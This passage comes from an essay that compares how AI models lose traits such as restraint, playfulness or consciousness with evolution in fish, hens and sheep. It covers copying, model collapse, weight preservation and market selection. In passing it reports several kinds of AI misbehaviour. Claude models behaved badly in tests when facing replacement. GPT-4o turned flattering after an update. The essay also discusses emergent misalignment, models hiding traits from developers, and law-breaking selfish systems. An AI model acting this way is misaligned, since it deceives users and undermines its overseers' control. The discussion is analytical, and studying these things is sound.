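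A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in these side effects, with initiative, detailed explanation and step-by-step help at one end and brevity at the other. Developers who shorten a model's output to save money may therefore also weaken its initiative, though retraining does not necessarily have the same side effects as steering.

Some adjustments are fairly precise. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering towards nervousness affected carelessness much less, although the two traits have closely related vectors. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering only under certain conditions often reduced side effects without making the steering less effective.

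### Consciousness and difficult problems

Competition could remove consciousness from a conscious AI system most easily if the system worked just as well without it. Nobody has shown that any AI system is conscious, but people have argued about whether a very capable one would need to be.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that superintelligent AI might do without consciousness. Learner drivers have to think about every movement, but with experience they can change gear without noticing. A system that found everything easy might likewise never need effortful conscious processing.

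Eric Schwitzgebel, also a philosopher, objects in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that such a system would have rivals. AI systems that can copy themselves would probably multiply until resources became scarce, even if they could use nearly all the energy within reach. A superintelligence that wants land may then have to take it from another superintelligence, which would be difficult for both. He adds that the competition need not be hostile, and that selection could favour loyalty, benevolence or artistic taste.

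Bostrom described the loss of consciousness through competition as a possibility, not a prediction. Schwitzgebel replied that competition keeps producing difficult problems, which might require conscious processing. But continued difficulty would preserve consciousness only if solving such problems requires it, or if the most efficient machinery for solving them happens to produce it. A chess program faces difficult problems when it plays an equally strong opponent, for example, but nobody concludes from this that it is conscious.

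### A workspace in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, bears on part of this question. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain run in parallel outside awareness. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read from. A person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

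Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models by searching for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

where h is the activity in that layer and h′ is the activity in the last layer, which determines the next token. The fraction describes how much a small change in h alters h′, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged over 1,000 prompts so that J would capture a general readiness to say something, and not just its role in one particular text. Applying J to the model's activity at any moment gives a ranking of the words it is disposed to say.

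These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the output. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five in a task that also told it to introspect, "halfway" and "done" ranked high. Only a few such words are strongly active at any moment, and they make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. The J-space behaves like a workspace mainly in the middle layers, and most of the model's internal activity lies outside it.

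A model with its J-space suppressed could still speak fluently, understand its input and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The J-space also affected behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the words this training had added to the J-space largely undid the improvement.

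This does not establish that Claude experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested functional properties, such as whether the model can report a piece of information and reason with it. They take no position on subjective experience, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to such functions. Global workspace theory is itself disputed, and the model lacks features that the theory ascribes to the brain, including clearly separate input processors and loops that send information back to them. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, adds that the result doesn't show that Claude lacks experience either.

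If a workspace of this kind were enough for consciousness, demand for difficult reasoning would help preserve consciousness. A firm could still lose the workspace by distilling a small model for routine work, since fluent speech and simple inferences apparently don't need it. If consciousness depends on something else, such as the missing loops, these models could reason well without being conscious, and the performance loss from removing the workspace would not protect consciousness.

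### When entanglement protects a trait

Entanglement with other traits protects a valued trait if removing it would damage something the firm both measures and can sell. Suppose deleting a model's playfulness would save $1 million a year in computing but cost $3 million in sales, because the model would write worse advertisements. A firm that tests its model on advertisements will keep the playfulness, even if nobody there cares about play, but a firm that tests only programming may delete it and discover the loss later.

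The same link can cause a trait to be removed along with the target. If playfulness shared machinery with long-windedness instead, training for brevity would weaken both. Restraint is at risk because changing a model's whole character may be easier for a training algorithm than changing a single habit.

Evolution sometimes separates linked traits. Sticklebacks need the gene *Pitx1* to develop several parts of the body, yet some lake populations have lost their pelvic spines. In 2010 Frank Chan, David Kingsley and colleagues traced the loss to deletions in a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in the pelvis. The gene remained intact and kept working elsewhere. Such a mutation has to arise by chance, whereas engineers can search for an equivalent change in an AI system.

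AI researchers have already separated some traits that at first seemed inseparable. One form of refusal training damaged reasoning, but rephrasing the safety examples removed most of the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment that blocked a small set of internal directions, associated with a malicious character, throughout harmful fine-tuning. The rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Editing the weights after the training did not remove the misaligned disposition.

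A link between two traits may therefore protect one of them only until someone finds an easy way to separate them. A firm has a financial reason to look for one if the trait costs it money. The same methods could keep a valued trait from being removed along with the targeted one, but the developer would have to know about the valued trait and find the directions in the model that encode it before training starts.

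## What does exact copying change?

A developer who accidentally damages a valued trait in a model can go back to the previous version if someone saved it. Organisms have no saved version of their DNA to go back to. Each copy is made from the previous one and repeats any errors in it.

DNA copying is still very accurate. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018) estimate in *Fidelity of DNA replication* that the enzymes that copy DNA insert one wrong letter in every 10,000 to 100,000. Most of these enzymes then proofread by cutting off a mismatched letter and trying again, which makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate. A separate repair system corrects many of the remaining errors, leaving one per 100 million to 10 billion letters.

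Microbes have short genomes, so nearly all copies of them are perfect. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* gives 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per copied genome, or roughly one imperfect copy in 300. The human genome is much longer, and cells copy it many times between generations. According to *A sibling study of variation in parental mutation rates*, a person is born with on the order of 100 new mutations.

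A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. A DNA letter can hold two bits, so the same information would take up 560 billion letters, and a cell that copied them would make between 56 and 5,600 errors. Computers make copying errors too, and Boudry and Friederich list poor equipment, noise and cosmic rays among the causes in *The Selfish Machine*. But software can check a copy by calculating a short fingerprint of the original file, typically 256 bits long, and another of the copy. If the copy contains an error, the chance that the fingerprints still match is about one in 10⁷⁷. If they differ, the computer discards the copy and makes another.

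This check also stops errors from building up. A cell compares a new strand of DNA only with the strand it has just copied, so an error that escapes repair is passed on to later copies. By contrast, a fingerprint recorded today can still reveal an error decades later, even in a copy of a copy. A cosmic ray may change a bit in the memory of a running model, but new copies come from the stored file and don't inherit the change, just as children don't inherit a mutation in a parent's skin.

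Organisms would benefit from more accurate copying, since mutations do more harm than good on average. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reasons why selection hasn't eliminated them. A gene that slightly raises the error rate may do too little harm for selection to overcome drift, or the drawbacks of further accuracy may outweigh its benefits. Checking a copy of an AI system's files for errors takes little computing time, and the procedure doesn't have to evolve.

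### Consequences for an unchanged model

A model would be just as good at telling jokes after a thousand years without being asked for one, because its file doesn't decay as unused genes do.

Exact copying also prevents a slow decline that biologists call Muller's ratchet, which affects organisms that reproduce without sex. Suppose that each individual acquires U new harmful mutations on average, and that each mutation lowers its fitness by a proportion s. Once the population has settled, the number of individuals with the fewest harmful mutations is about

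N e^(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, as given in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*. If U is 0.1 and s is 0.02, this best group has only about seven members in a population of 1,000. Sooner or later all seven will die without offspring or pass on a new mutation. The best group is then gone, and since harmful mutations hardly ever reverse, the population has permanently lost a little fitness. The next-best group then faces the same risk. In a population of a million, the best group would have about 6,700 members and would be much harder to lose by accident.

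Sexual reproduction can recreate the best group by combining undamaged parts of two genomes. *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* mentions the ratchet as a possible reason asexual vertebrates are rare and mostly of recent origin. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* notes that researchers have observed the ratchet directly in several experiments. Copies of a model don't reproduce sexually either, but their U is zero, so by the formula all N copies belong to the best group.

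Exact copying also preserves any flaw that the model had from the start. In a population of fish, some individuals would probably lack the flaw, and selection could favour them. Selection can't remove the flaw from a set of identical copies, because the selection term of the Price equation is zero when a trait doesn't vary. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model and makes more of those whose customers are happiest, the new copies have the same weights as the old ones. Boudry and Friederich give most computer viruses as an example of things that reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation.

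Copies with the same weights can still differ in their instructions or in the notes they save while working, and selection can act on these differences. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects users to adapt their models to different tasks, which changes the weights. Exact copying therefore limits selection among copies of one version but doesn't prevent selection among versions.

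Exact copying also means that a population of copies has no reserve of rare variants. Sea-run sticklebacks carried the variants for fewer armour plates long before they reached Loberg Lake, so those variants could spread there. If all copies of a model lack a sense of humour, the trait has to come from another model, new training or an archive.

### Bringing a trait back

Organisms seldom regain a complex trait in its original form. Biologists call this Dollo's law, after the palaeontologist Louis Dollo. The law has exceptions. For example, John Wiens concluded in 2011 that a species of frog had regained the lower-jaw teeth its ancestors lost more than 200 million years earlier.

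The law holds because many different mutations can disable a gene, but only a few can repair a particular defect. *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms* estimates that a mutation is thousands of times less likely to restore a gene's function than to damage it. If a trait needs ten genes and all ten are broken, repairing one brings no benefit, so selection won't preserve that repair while the other nine are still broken.

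An archive would avoid the problem. Some bacteria have a crude archive, because they can take up DNA that dead cells have left in their surroundings. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* suggests that this can reverse the ratchet even after a harmful mutation has spread to every living cell, but only if the old DNA decays very slowly.

A developer who has a model's old weights can restore a lost trait as soon as the old model loads. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days after users objected to its withdrawal in 2025. But loading the old weights restores the entire old model, including its flaws. A developer who wants the old model's playfulness together with the new model's programming skills must transfer the playfulness to the new model, for instance by training the new model on text that the old one writes.

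Averaging the weights of the two models takes less computation but can do harm. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested this with three lines of descent from one language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each line learned six skills, one per generation, and stored them in a small set of added weights. Lines that never merged with another model reached an average accuracy of 80 percent on the six skills. Lines that averaged their added weights with those of an ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66 percent, and lines that did so with a contemporary from another line in every generation fell to 27 percent. Averaging with an ancestor evidently did less harm than averaging with a contemporary. The experiment can't show how well averaging restores a lost trait, because the lines that never merged had kept their old skills.

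### What an archive can't guarantee

Storing a 140-gigabyte file costs about $3 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls preserving weights a small and low-cost first step. The company promises that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released publicly and every model it uses significantly for its own work from then on.

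Anthropic gives several reasons. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears, and researchers want to study old models. In tests, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Finally, the company considers it possible, though speculative, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It therefore also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but doesn't promise to act on them.

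Anthropic does not promise to keep every old model running. A stored file needs only disk space, but a model in service needs chips and maintenance, and Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it describes as playful and prone to philosophical monologues. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but paying users of its website can still talk to it, and others can request access. A company can therefore pay to keep such traits available after the model that has them is out of date, though Anthropic has not committed to doing this for its other models.

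Exact copies are also easy to destroy completely. A lost trait may leave a broken gene from which someone could reconstruct part of it, but deleting the last copy of a file leaves no such remnant. Anthropic's promise to store its models lasts only as long as the company does, and only the company can decide to run them. Downloadable models are safer in this respect, because thousands of people may have copies and no single owner can delete them all.

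A preserved trait has no effect on anyone until somebody runs the model, and a file can also outlive the software and chips it needs. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models once a month, which would take little computing but could take more work if the software they depend on is hard to install. Even a working model may have no users if it knows nothing about the last ten years. *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's promise a good precedent but doubts that preservation does much directly.

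### Successors trained from scratch

Exact copying matters less when a developer replaces a model. The successor may start from the old weights, but developers often train a new network from random ones, particularly if its size or design is different. Hendrycks points out that the new model will still resemble the old one because developers reuse successful designs, datasets and training environments. They also borrow from competitors, which Boudry and Friederich compare to the exchange of genes between unrelated bacteria.

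Developers can copy data and code as exactly as weights, but a new model trained with them is not an exact copy of the original, because the starting weights and the order of the training text usually differ. Whether a trait reappears in the new model depends mostly on which stage of training produces it.

Traits that a model absorbs from human text come back with every pretraining run. If a developer trains the jokes out of one model, the next one will learn again from the same novels and internet forums how to be funny. This resembles gene flow, in which immigrants keep bringing a variant into a population that would otherwise lose it. In the cave model of Cartwright and colleagues, m is the share of adult fish that come from the surface. If all of them do, m is 1 and the formula reduces to

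Q(1 − u) + u

which is almost exactly Q, the frequency of the blindness variant on the surface. The history of the cave then makes no difference, because each generation starts again with surface fish. A new network trained entirely on human text likewise starts again with human traits, however many of them its predecessor had lost.

To keep such a trait out, a developer must filter the training text again for every new model, and this hasn't worked very well for dispositions. Suppressing the trait in post-training works for one model at a time. Removing a human trait from AI systems is therefore less permanent than fish losing their eyes in a sealed cave, where no sighted fish arrive.

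Traits from post-training, by contrast, are absent from a new network by default. It won't reliably refuse dangerous requests unless the developer trains it to, and the developer has to pay for that training each time. Even if the cost is small, a developer in a hurry can eliminate the trait by skipping this step. Some habits of existing assistants may return through pretraining, since the web now contains a lot of text they wrote, but probably not consistently enough to rely on.

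Competition could therefore threaten restraint sooner than playfulness, even if both were equally disadvantageous. A fish inherits the genes for its eyes even if it has no use for them, but restraint can disappear between one model and the next because nobody built it into the new one.

### Forgetting during further training

If a successor does start from the old weights, further training can still erode what they contain. This happens because each training step reduces errors on the new material and ignores everything else. Let a be the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise errors on an old task fastest, and b the same for the new task. A step of size η against b changes the error on the old task by about

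−η (a·b)

where a·b is the inner product. If it is negative, the two tasks conflict, as safety and reasoning can, and the old error rises. Over thousands of steps, the model can lose the old ability.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. If the old examples have a weight of c, the change becomes

−η (a·b + c‖a‖²)

and since ‖a‖² is never negative, a large enough c keeps the old error from rising. With a·b at −0.2 and ‖a‖² at 1, any c above 0.2 is enough, at least for small steps.

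Gilestro used replay in all the experiments with six skills, training each line on 300 examples of its new skill and 150 of older ones. In the lines that never merged or could decline to merge, accuracy on the first skill rose from 85 to 88 percent over the six generations. He didn't repeat the experiments without replay, so we can't tell how much the lines would have forgotten without it. He also notes that a model that seems to have forgotten a skill sometimes still has it but fails to recognise which task the user wants.

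Replay reliably protects only the abilities the developer thought to include, so a habit such as refusing can still weaken during long training on harmless tasks.

### Model collapse

Loss in transmission can also happen when new models learn from text that older models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The models first lose rare content, and eventually their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

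Part of this is drift. Suppose one in 100 texts by a model contains a joke, and a developer trains the next model from scratch on 100 of that model's texts, chosen at random. Suppose also that the new model jokes exactly as often as its training texts do.

| Jokes among the 100 texts | Probability (%) | How often the next model jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | Never |
| 1 | 37 | In 1 percent of texts |
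| 2 | 18 | In 2 percent of texts |
| 3 or more | 8 | In at least 3 percent of texts |

The average share of texts with a joke stays at 1 percent, but a model that never jokes can't pass jokes on. If the developer repeats the procedure, the probability that the jokes are gone rises to about 53 percent after two generations. Shumailov and colleagues show that in a mathematical model of this kind, content with a starting frequency of q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. The jokes therefore disappear in 99 percent of cases, and in the other 1 percent every text ends up containing a joke. In a small population, a gene variant with no effect on fitness disappears or spreads to every member with the same probabilities. Gilestro points out that the two processes are mathematically identical.

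With larger samples, drift affects only very rare content. If the developer uses 10,000 texts instead of 100, the probability of losing all the jokes in one generation is less than one in 10⁴³. Content is most at risk if it would appear only about once in the sample or less often. A training set with a billion documents could easily miss an obscure dialect but would be very unlikely to miss humour. A post-training set with 1,000 examples could miss much more common content, though a model that already has a trait doesn't necessarily lose it when the examples leave it out.

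Real networks add errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

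The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids unusual text. This probably made the collapse worse than random sampling would have, because it in effect selected against rare content in addition to letting it drift. When the researchers discouraged the models from repeating themselves, the results got worse.

Gilestro found that networks can lose variety more slowly or faster than pure drift predicts. Two networks that generated sequences lost it more slowly, because they kept assigning some probability to things they had never seen. A network that drew handwritten digits favoured its most common results and lost variety faster. When each generation was trained only on its predecessor's drawings, the network went from thirty kinds of digit to one within fifteen generations.

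### Keeping the original data

The developer can prevent much of this by keeping some of the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues added a random 10 percent of the real articles in each generation, performance declined only slightly. These models also trained for twice as long in each generation, so the original data may not account for all of the difference. In Gilestro's experiment with digits, a 10 percent share of real drawings preserved all thirty kinds.

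In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the benefit for linear regression, a simple method of fitting data. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the developer adds the new data and keeps everything older, the error grows only as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

where n is the number of generations. After ten generations the sum is about 1.55, compared with 10 when the data are replaced, and it never exceeds 1.65. Real data make up only a tenth of the collection by then.

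In his simplified model, Gilestro found that the number of real examples matters more than their share. If m real examples enter each generation and are a small minority, the population keeps about

2m / (2m + 1)

of the original diversity, which is the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95 percent, regardless of how much generated text surrounds them. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation can keep a small population from losing most of its genetic diversity.

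A high overall diversity doesn't guarantee that a particular rare trait survives. If a trait appears in a share p of real texts, the probability that at least one of m texts contains it is

1 − e^(−mp)

so a trait found in one text in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 real texts, and a 95 percent chance among 30,000. Even then, the next model may fail to learn it from a single example. It is far more efficient to choose texts that contain the trait. When Gilestro spent the same number of real examples on one of ten topics, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when he spread the examples over all ten. This helps only with traits that someone has decided to protect.

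Other recent results are less reassuring. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examine a common type of image generator that receives a fixed share of fresh data in each generation. The latter distinguishes four sources of error and finds that one, from cutting a mathematical process short, is enough to make the models drift from the original data.

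These results conflict with Gilestro's less than they seem to, because the word "collapse" covers both a small permanent shortfall and an almost complete loss of variety. In his formula, some diversity is always missing, but very little when m is large. No threshold separates safe models from collapsing ones, so a developer has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

Post-training has the least protection because it uses so little human text. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models generated more than 98 percent of the data for this stage. A disposition such as restraint may then pass from model to model with hardly any human examples to correct it, although traits can also pass through unrelated text written by a related model. Pretraining still draws mainly on human writing, but Gilestro notes that people who write with language models begin to sound like one another. Developers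 can store exact copies of older text and reuse them, which would preserve the humour of earlier decades, but they would need new human writing to pick up the humour of later ones.

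## Do firms select as nature does?

Companies decide which AI models to build, sell and retire, whereas nobody decides which fish in a cave leave descendants. Researchers disagree about whether these decisions are a form of natural selection or closer to breeding dogs and sheep. The difference matters for traits that use up resources. A breeder can keep an animal with a useless trait because he likes it, and a company may be able to do the same with a model if it can afford to.

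### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI systems even while people are in charge of them. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of the conditions requires genes, so Hendrycks also applies them to languages, car designs and web browsers.

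AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. They differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse what worked. Customers adopt some systems more than others. In a more exact version of the argument, Hendrycks adds that selection favours a trait only if the trait itself helps cause the difference in success. If a witty model sells well only because it is cheap, wit becomes more common even though selection is favouring the low price.

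The three conditions show that selection takes place, but not which traits it favours. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one AI system must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to do better. Likewise, a company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one its daily work depends on.

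How much a system loses by obeying the law depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule brings in $1 million and carries a 10 percent risk of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so a system that breaks the rule gains $500,000 on average. If the fine were $20 million, it would lose $1 million on average.

Hendrycks thinks that AI has already lost some valuable traits through competition. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and its parts had separate functions. Neural networks then replaced such programs in most areas because they performed better and could do more. Developers gave up transparency by adopting them, although probably few wanted opaque systems. This example shows that developers will give up a safety property for a large gain in ability, but it is weaker evidence that they would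 do so to save a little money.

Hendrycks also anticipates the objection that people, rather than nature, do the selecting. He replies that a manager who must keep up with rivals has little real choice, and that most decisions about AI result from competition rather than what the people involved would ideally want. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

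### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing, which has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premises require only the broad sense, which includes breeding, but his forecast of selfish machines requires selection that no one guides.

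Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and they name several respects in which AI development is less Darwinian, including its use of foresight. An engineer who changes an aircraft wing can partly predict the effect from the laws of physics, whereas mutations occur regardless of their effects. People also use foresight when they choose which variants to keep, which Boudry and Friederich consider more important. Even if every change to a model were random, people could still pick the variants that served their purposes.

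Another difference is that a fish inherits its genes from two parents, while a company can copy features from any competitor, especially one that publishes its models. Lines of descent then become so tangled that, according to Boudry and Friederich, natural selection "loses traction". A company can recover a lost trait by copying a rival that still has it, but it can also copy a rival's decision to remove a trait before either company has lost a customer.

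The last difference is control over reproduction, which biologists commonly use to judge whether a population is domesticated. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich would call AI systems feral if they began to copy themselves without supervision, a possibility that researchers disputed in 2026. They agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral systems could produce dangerous ones.

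### What breeders change without meaning to

Domesticated animals also lose traits that take up a lot of time or energy. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin mentions hens called "everlasting layers", which never want to sit on their eggs. A hen stops laying while she broods, so a farmer who wants eggs has good reason to breed from hens that don't brood. Such hens would leave no chicks in the wild, but they have plenty on a farm because people or other hens hatch their eggs, much as specialists take over the abilities of Bostrom's uploads.

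Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection by humans. In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed according to a standard set in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals and get rid of the worst, without intending to change the breed. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of a later book, Darwin adds that methodical selection shades into unconscious selection, and that unconscious selection can produce great changes if it continues long enough.

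His best example concerns two English sheep breeders, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess. Both started with Leicester sheep from the same stock and bred them pure for more than fifty years. By then the two flocks looked like different varieties. Neither man had wanted or could have expected this. Each had presumably just kept the sheep he liked best, and their tastes must have differed slightly.

Darwin also observed that breeders can hardly select anything they can't see, and rarely care about an animal's internal parts. Varieties of cabbage differ greatly in their leaves, which people eat, but have almost identical flowers. A trait that nobody selects for or against can therefore stay much the same for a long time. But Darwin added that a change in one part of an organism tends to change others.

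Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o using several training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

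Users had rewarded individual answers that pleased them, and this had made the model less candid, though nobody had asked for that. This was unconscious selection, and it happened faster than any sheep breeder could manage. OpenAI could also undo it at once by going back to the previous version, whereas Buckley and Burgess would have had to find some of the original sheep.

### What domestication doesn't guarantee

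A domesticated system can be dangerous if its breeder wants it to be. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that breeds AI weapons for their ability to kill. People would control the reproduction of these weapons completely, as they do with fighting dogs, so the weapons would count as domesticated.

Breeders also make mistakes when they don't understand what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Developers of neural networks have a similar problem, because they can observe what a model does much more easily than they can explain it. A model might hide a trait from developers who would reject it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a model would have to be selfish already, so selection by humans can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary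 argument, but developers could still train such a model by accident.

Competition creates a different problem, because firms can together produce a result that none of them wants. Suppose two firms sell similar AI systems and each must decide whether to keep a costly form of restraint. The table gives one firm's annual profit in millions of dollars, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps restraint | Rival drops restraint |
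|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps restraint | 10 | 7 |
| Firm drops restraint | 12 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by dropping restraint. If both drop it, each earns 8 instead of 10, perhaps because accidents have made customers wary of AI in general. Both firms can foresee this outcome, but neither can avoid it alone. A penalty of 3 for dropping restraint would reverse the incentive. A firm that dropped restraint would then earn 9 instead of 10 if its rival kept restraint, and 5 instead of 7 if its rival didn't.

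Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can have results nobody intended, but they cite two technologies that became safer anyway. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become much safer over the decades, under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has so many uses and its workings are so hard to understand, but they see no reason why this should favour selfish systems.

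The airline example applies best to traits that protect the customer. A passenger who chooses a safe airline is buying his own safety. When an AI model refuses to help someone attack a computer network, the people it protects usually aren't the ones paying for the model. If an AI system were conscious, the main beneficiary of that trait might be the system itself, which isn't a customer. Such traits are more like the safety of people who live near a nuclear power station, where much of the pressure for safety has come from regulation rather than from customers, as it does for airlines.

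The disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore largely about how much freedom the selectors have. If a firm weakens its model's restraint because a rival has done so, Boudry and Friederich can say that someone chose this deliberately, while Hendrycks can say that any other choice would have put the firm out of business. Which description fits better depends on how inefficient a firm can be and still survive in its market.

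### How severely markets punish inefficiency

In older industries, economists have found large productivity differences between producers of similar goods. According to Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in the average American manufacturing industry makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is above five.

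These differences also last. The productivity gap between a plant and its industry shrinks to somewhere between 60 and 80 percent of its size each year, so the share that remains after n years is

ρⁿ

where ρ is between 0.6 and 0.8. The gap halves in about one and a half to three years. A plant that starts 30 percent below average would still be 2 to 10 percent below after five years. True differences probably last longer than this, because measurement errors and single bad years make some plants look temporarily worse than they are.

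Less productive businesses are more likely to close, and Syverson says this holds almost regardless of country, period or industry. But he notes that survival depends on profit, which depends on demand as well as productivity. A plant with loyal customers can stay open despite wasting materials. Similarly, an AI company could keep an expensive trait, such as a warm conversational style, if enough people were willing to pay for it.

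An industry can become more productive in two ways. Efficient firms can grow at the expense of inefficient ones, which corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation, or firms can improve internally, which corresponds to the transmission term. Syverson gives an extreme case of each. In American retail, nearly all productivity growth came from branches of national chains replacing less efficient single-store firms. In American iron ore mining, it came almost entirely from improvements at existing mines. When Brazilian ore became competitive around 1980, these mines loosened strict rules about which worker could do which task and shed workers they no longer needed. Output had been about two tons per worker-hour for decades, and by 1985 it had reached four.

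Internal change is usually the more important of the two. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, examined about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States during the years 2000 to 2007. Many theories of competition predict that a firm's market share changes each year by

f(π − Π̄) × s

where s is its current share, π its productivity, Π̄ the industry average and f an increasing function. If f simply multiplied the difference by 0.5, a firm with 10 percent of the market and productivity 20 percent above average would gain one percentage point a year. Dosi and colleagues found only a weak relationship in all four countries. Firms whose productivity had recently improved grew somewhat faster, but a high level of productivity made less difference.

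Giulio Bottazzi, Angelo Secchi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), an earlier study of French and Italian firms. According to Dosi and colleagues, relative productivity explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation in growth in that study. Efficient firms made higher profits year after year, but they didn't necessarily expand.

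Both results probably understate selection. Dosi and colleagues left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and they couldn't tell from their data whether a firm that disappeared from the records had closed. About half of all new firms close within five years, so the study may have missed much of the selection. Within the sample, selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

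An AI company could therefore keep a somewhat wasteful trait for years without failing. If firms without the trait grew 1 percent a year faster than the others, they would need 924 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of the market, according to the earlier formula for the spread of a variant. Such differences in growth alone would be a poor explanation for any rapid loss of wasteful traits from AI.

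Competition can put strong pressure on each firm even when selection between firms is weak. The iron mines changed drastically within five years under competition, but hardly any of the change came from efficient mines displacing inefficient ones. Managers who fear losing customers can abandon a costly practice much faster than the market could eliminate the firms that have it.

Selection between AI firms may be stronger than in manufacturing. Syverson compared local markets for ready-mixed concrete, which is expensive to transport. Where plants were close together, customers could easily switch to a cheaper one, and the least productive plants were missing. AI services have almost no transport costs, so their market may resemble these crowded ones wherever competitors offer similar products. But a firm may keep a trait that adds to its costs if the expense is too small for the firm or its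 customers to notice.

### Whether corporations evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corporations are subject to selection but don't evolve in the biological sense. Incompetent ones go bankrupt, so the survivors are more competent on average. But evolution also requires the survivors to pass on their characteristics, and a company that splits off from another may have little in common with it. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated. He compares corporations to stars. Some stars burn longer than others, so they are easier to find in the sky, but this doesn't make later stars burn longer.

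DNA preserves an improvement long enough for other improvements to build on it. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, after which another gene that depends on it can become useful. But if companies stopped resembling their ancestors after four generations, the effects of selection could not accumulate for longer than that.

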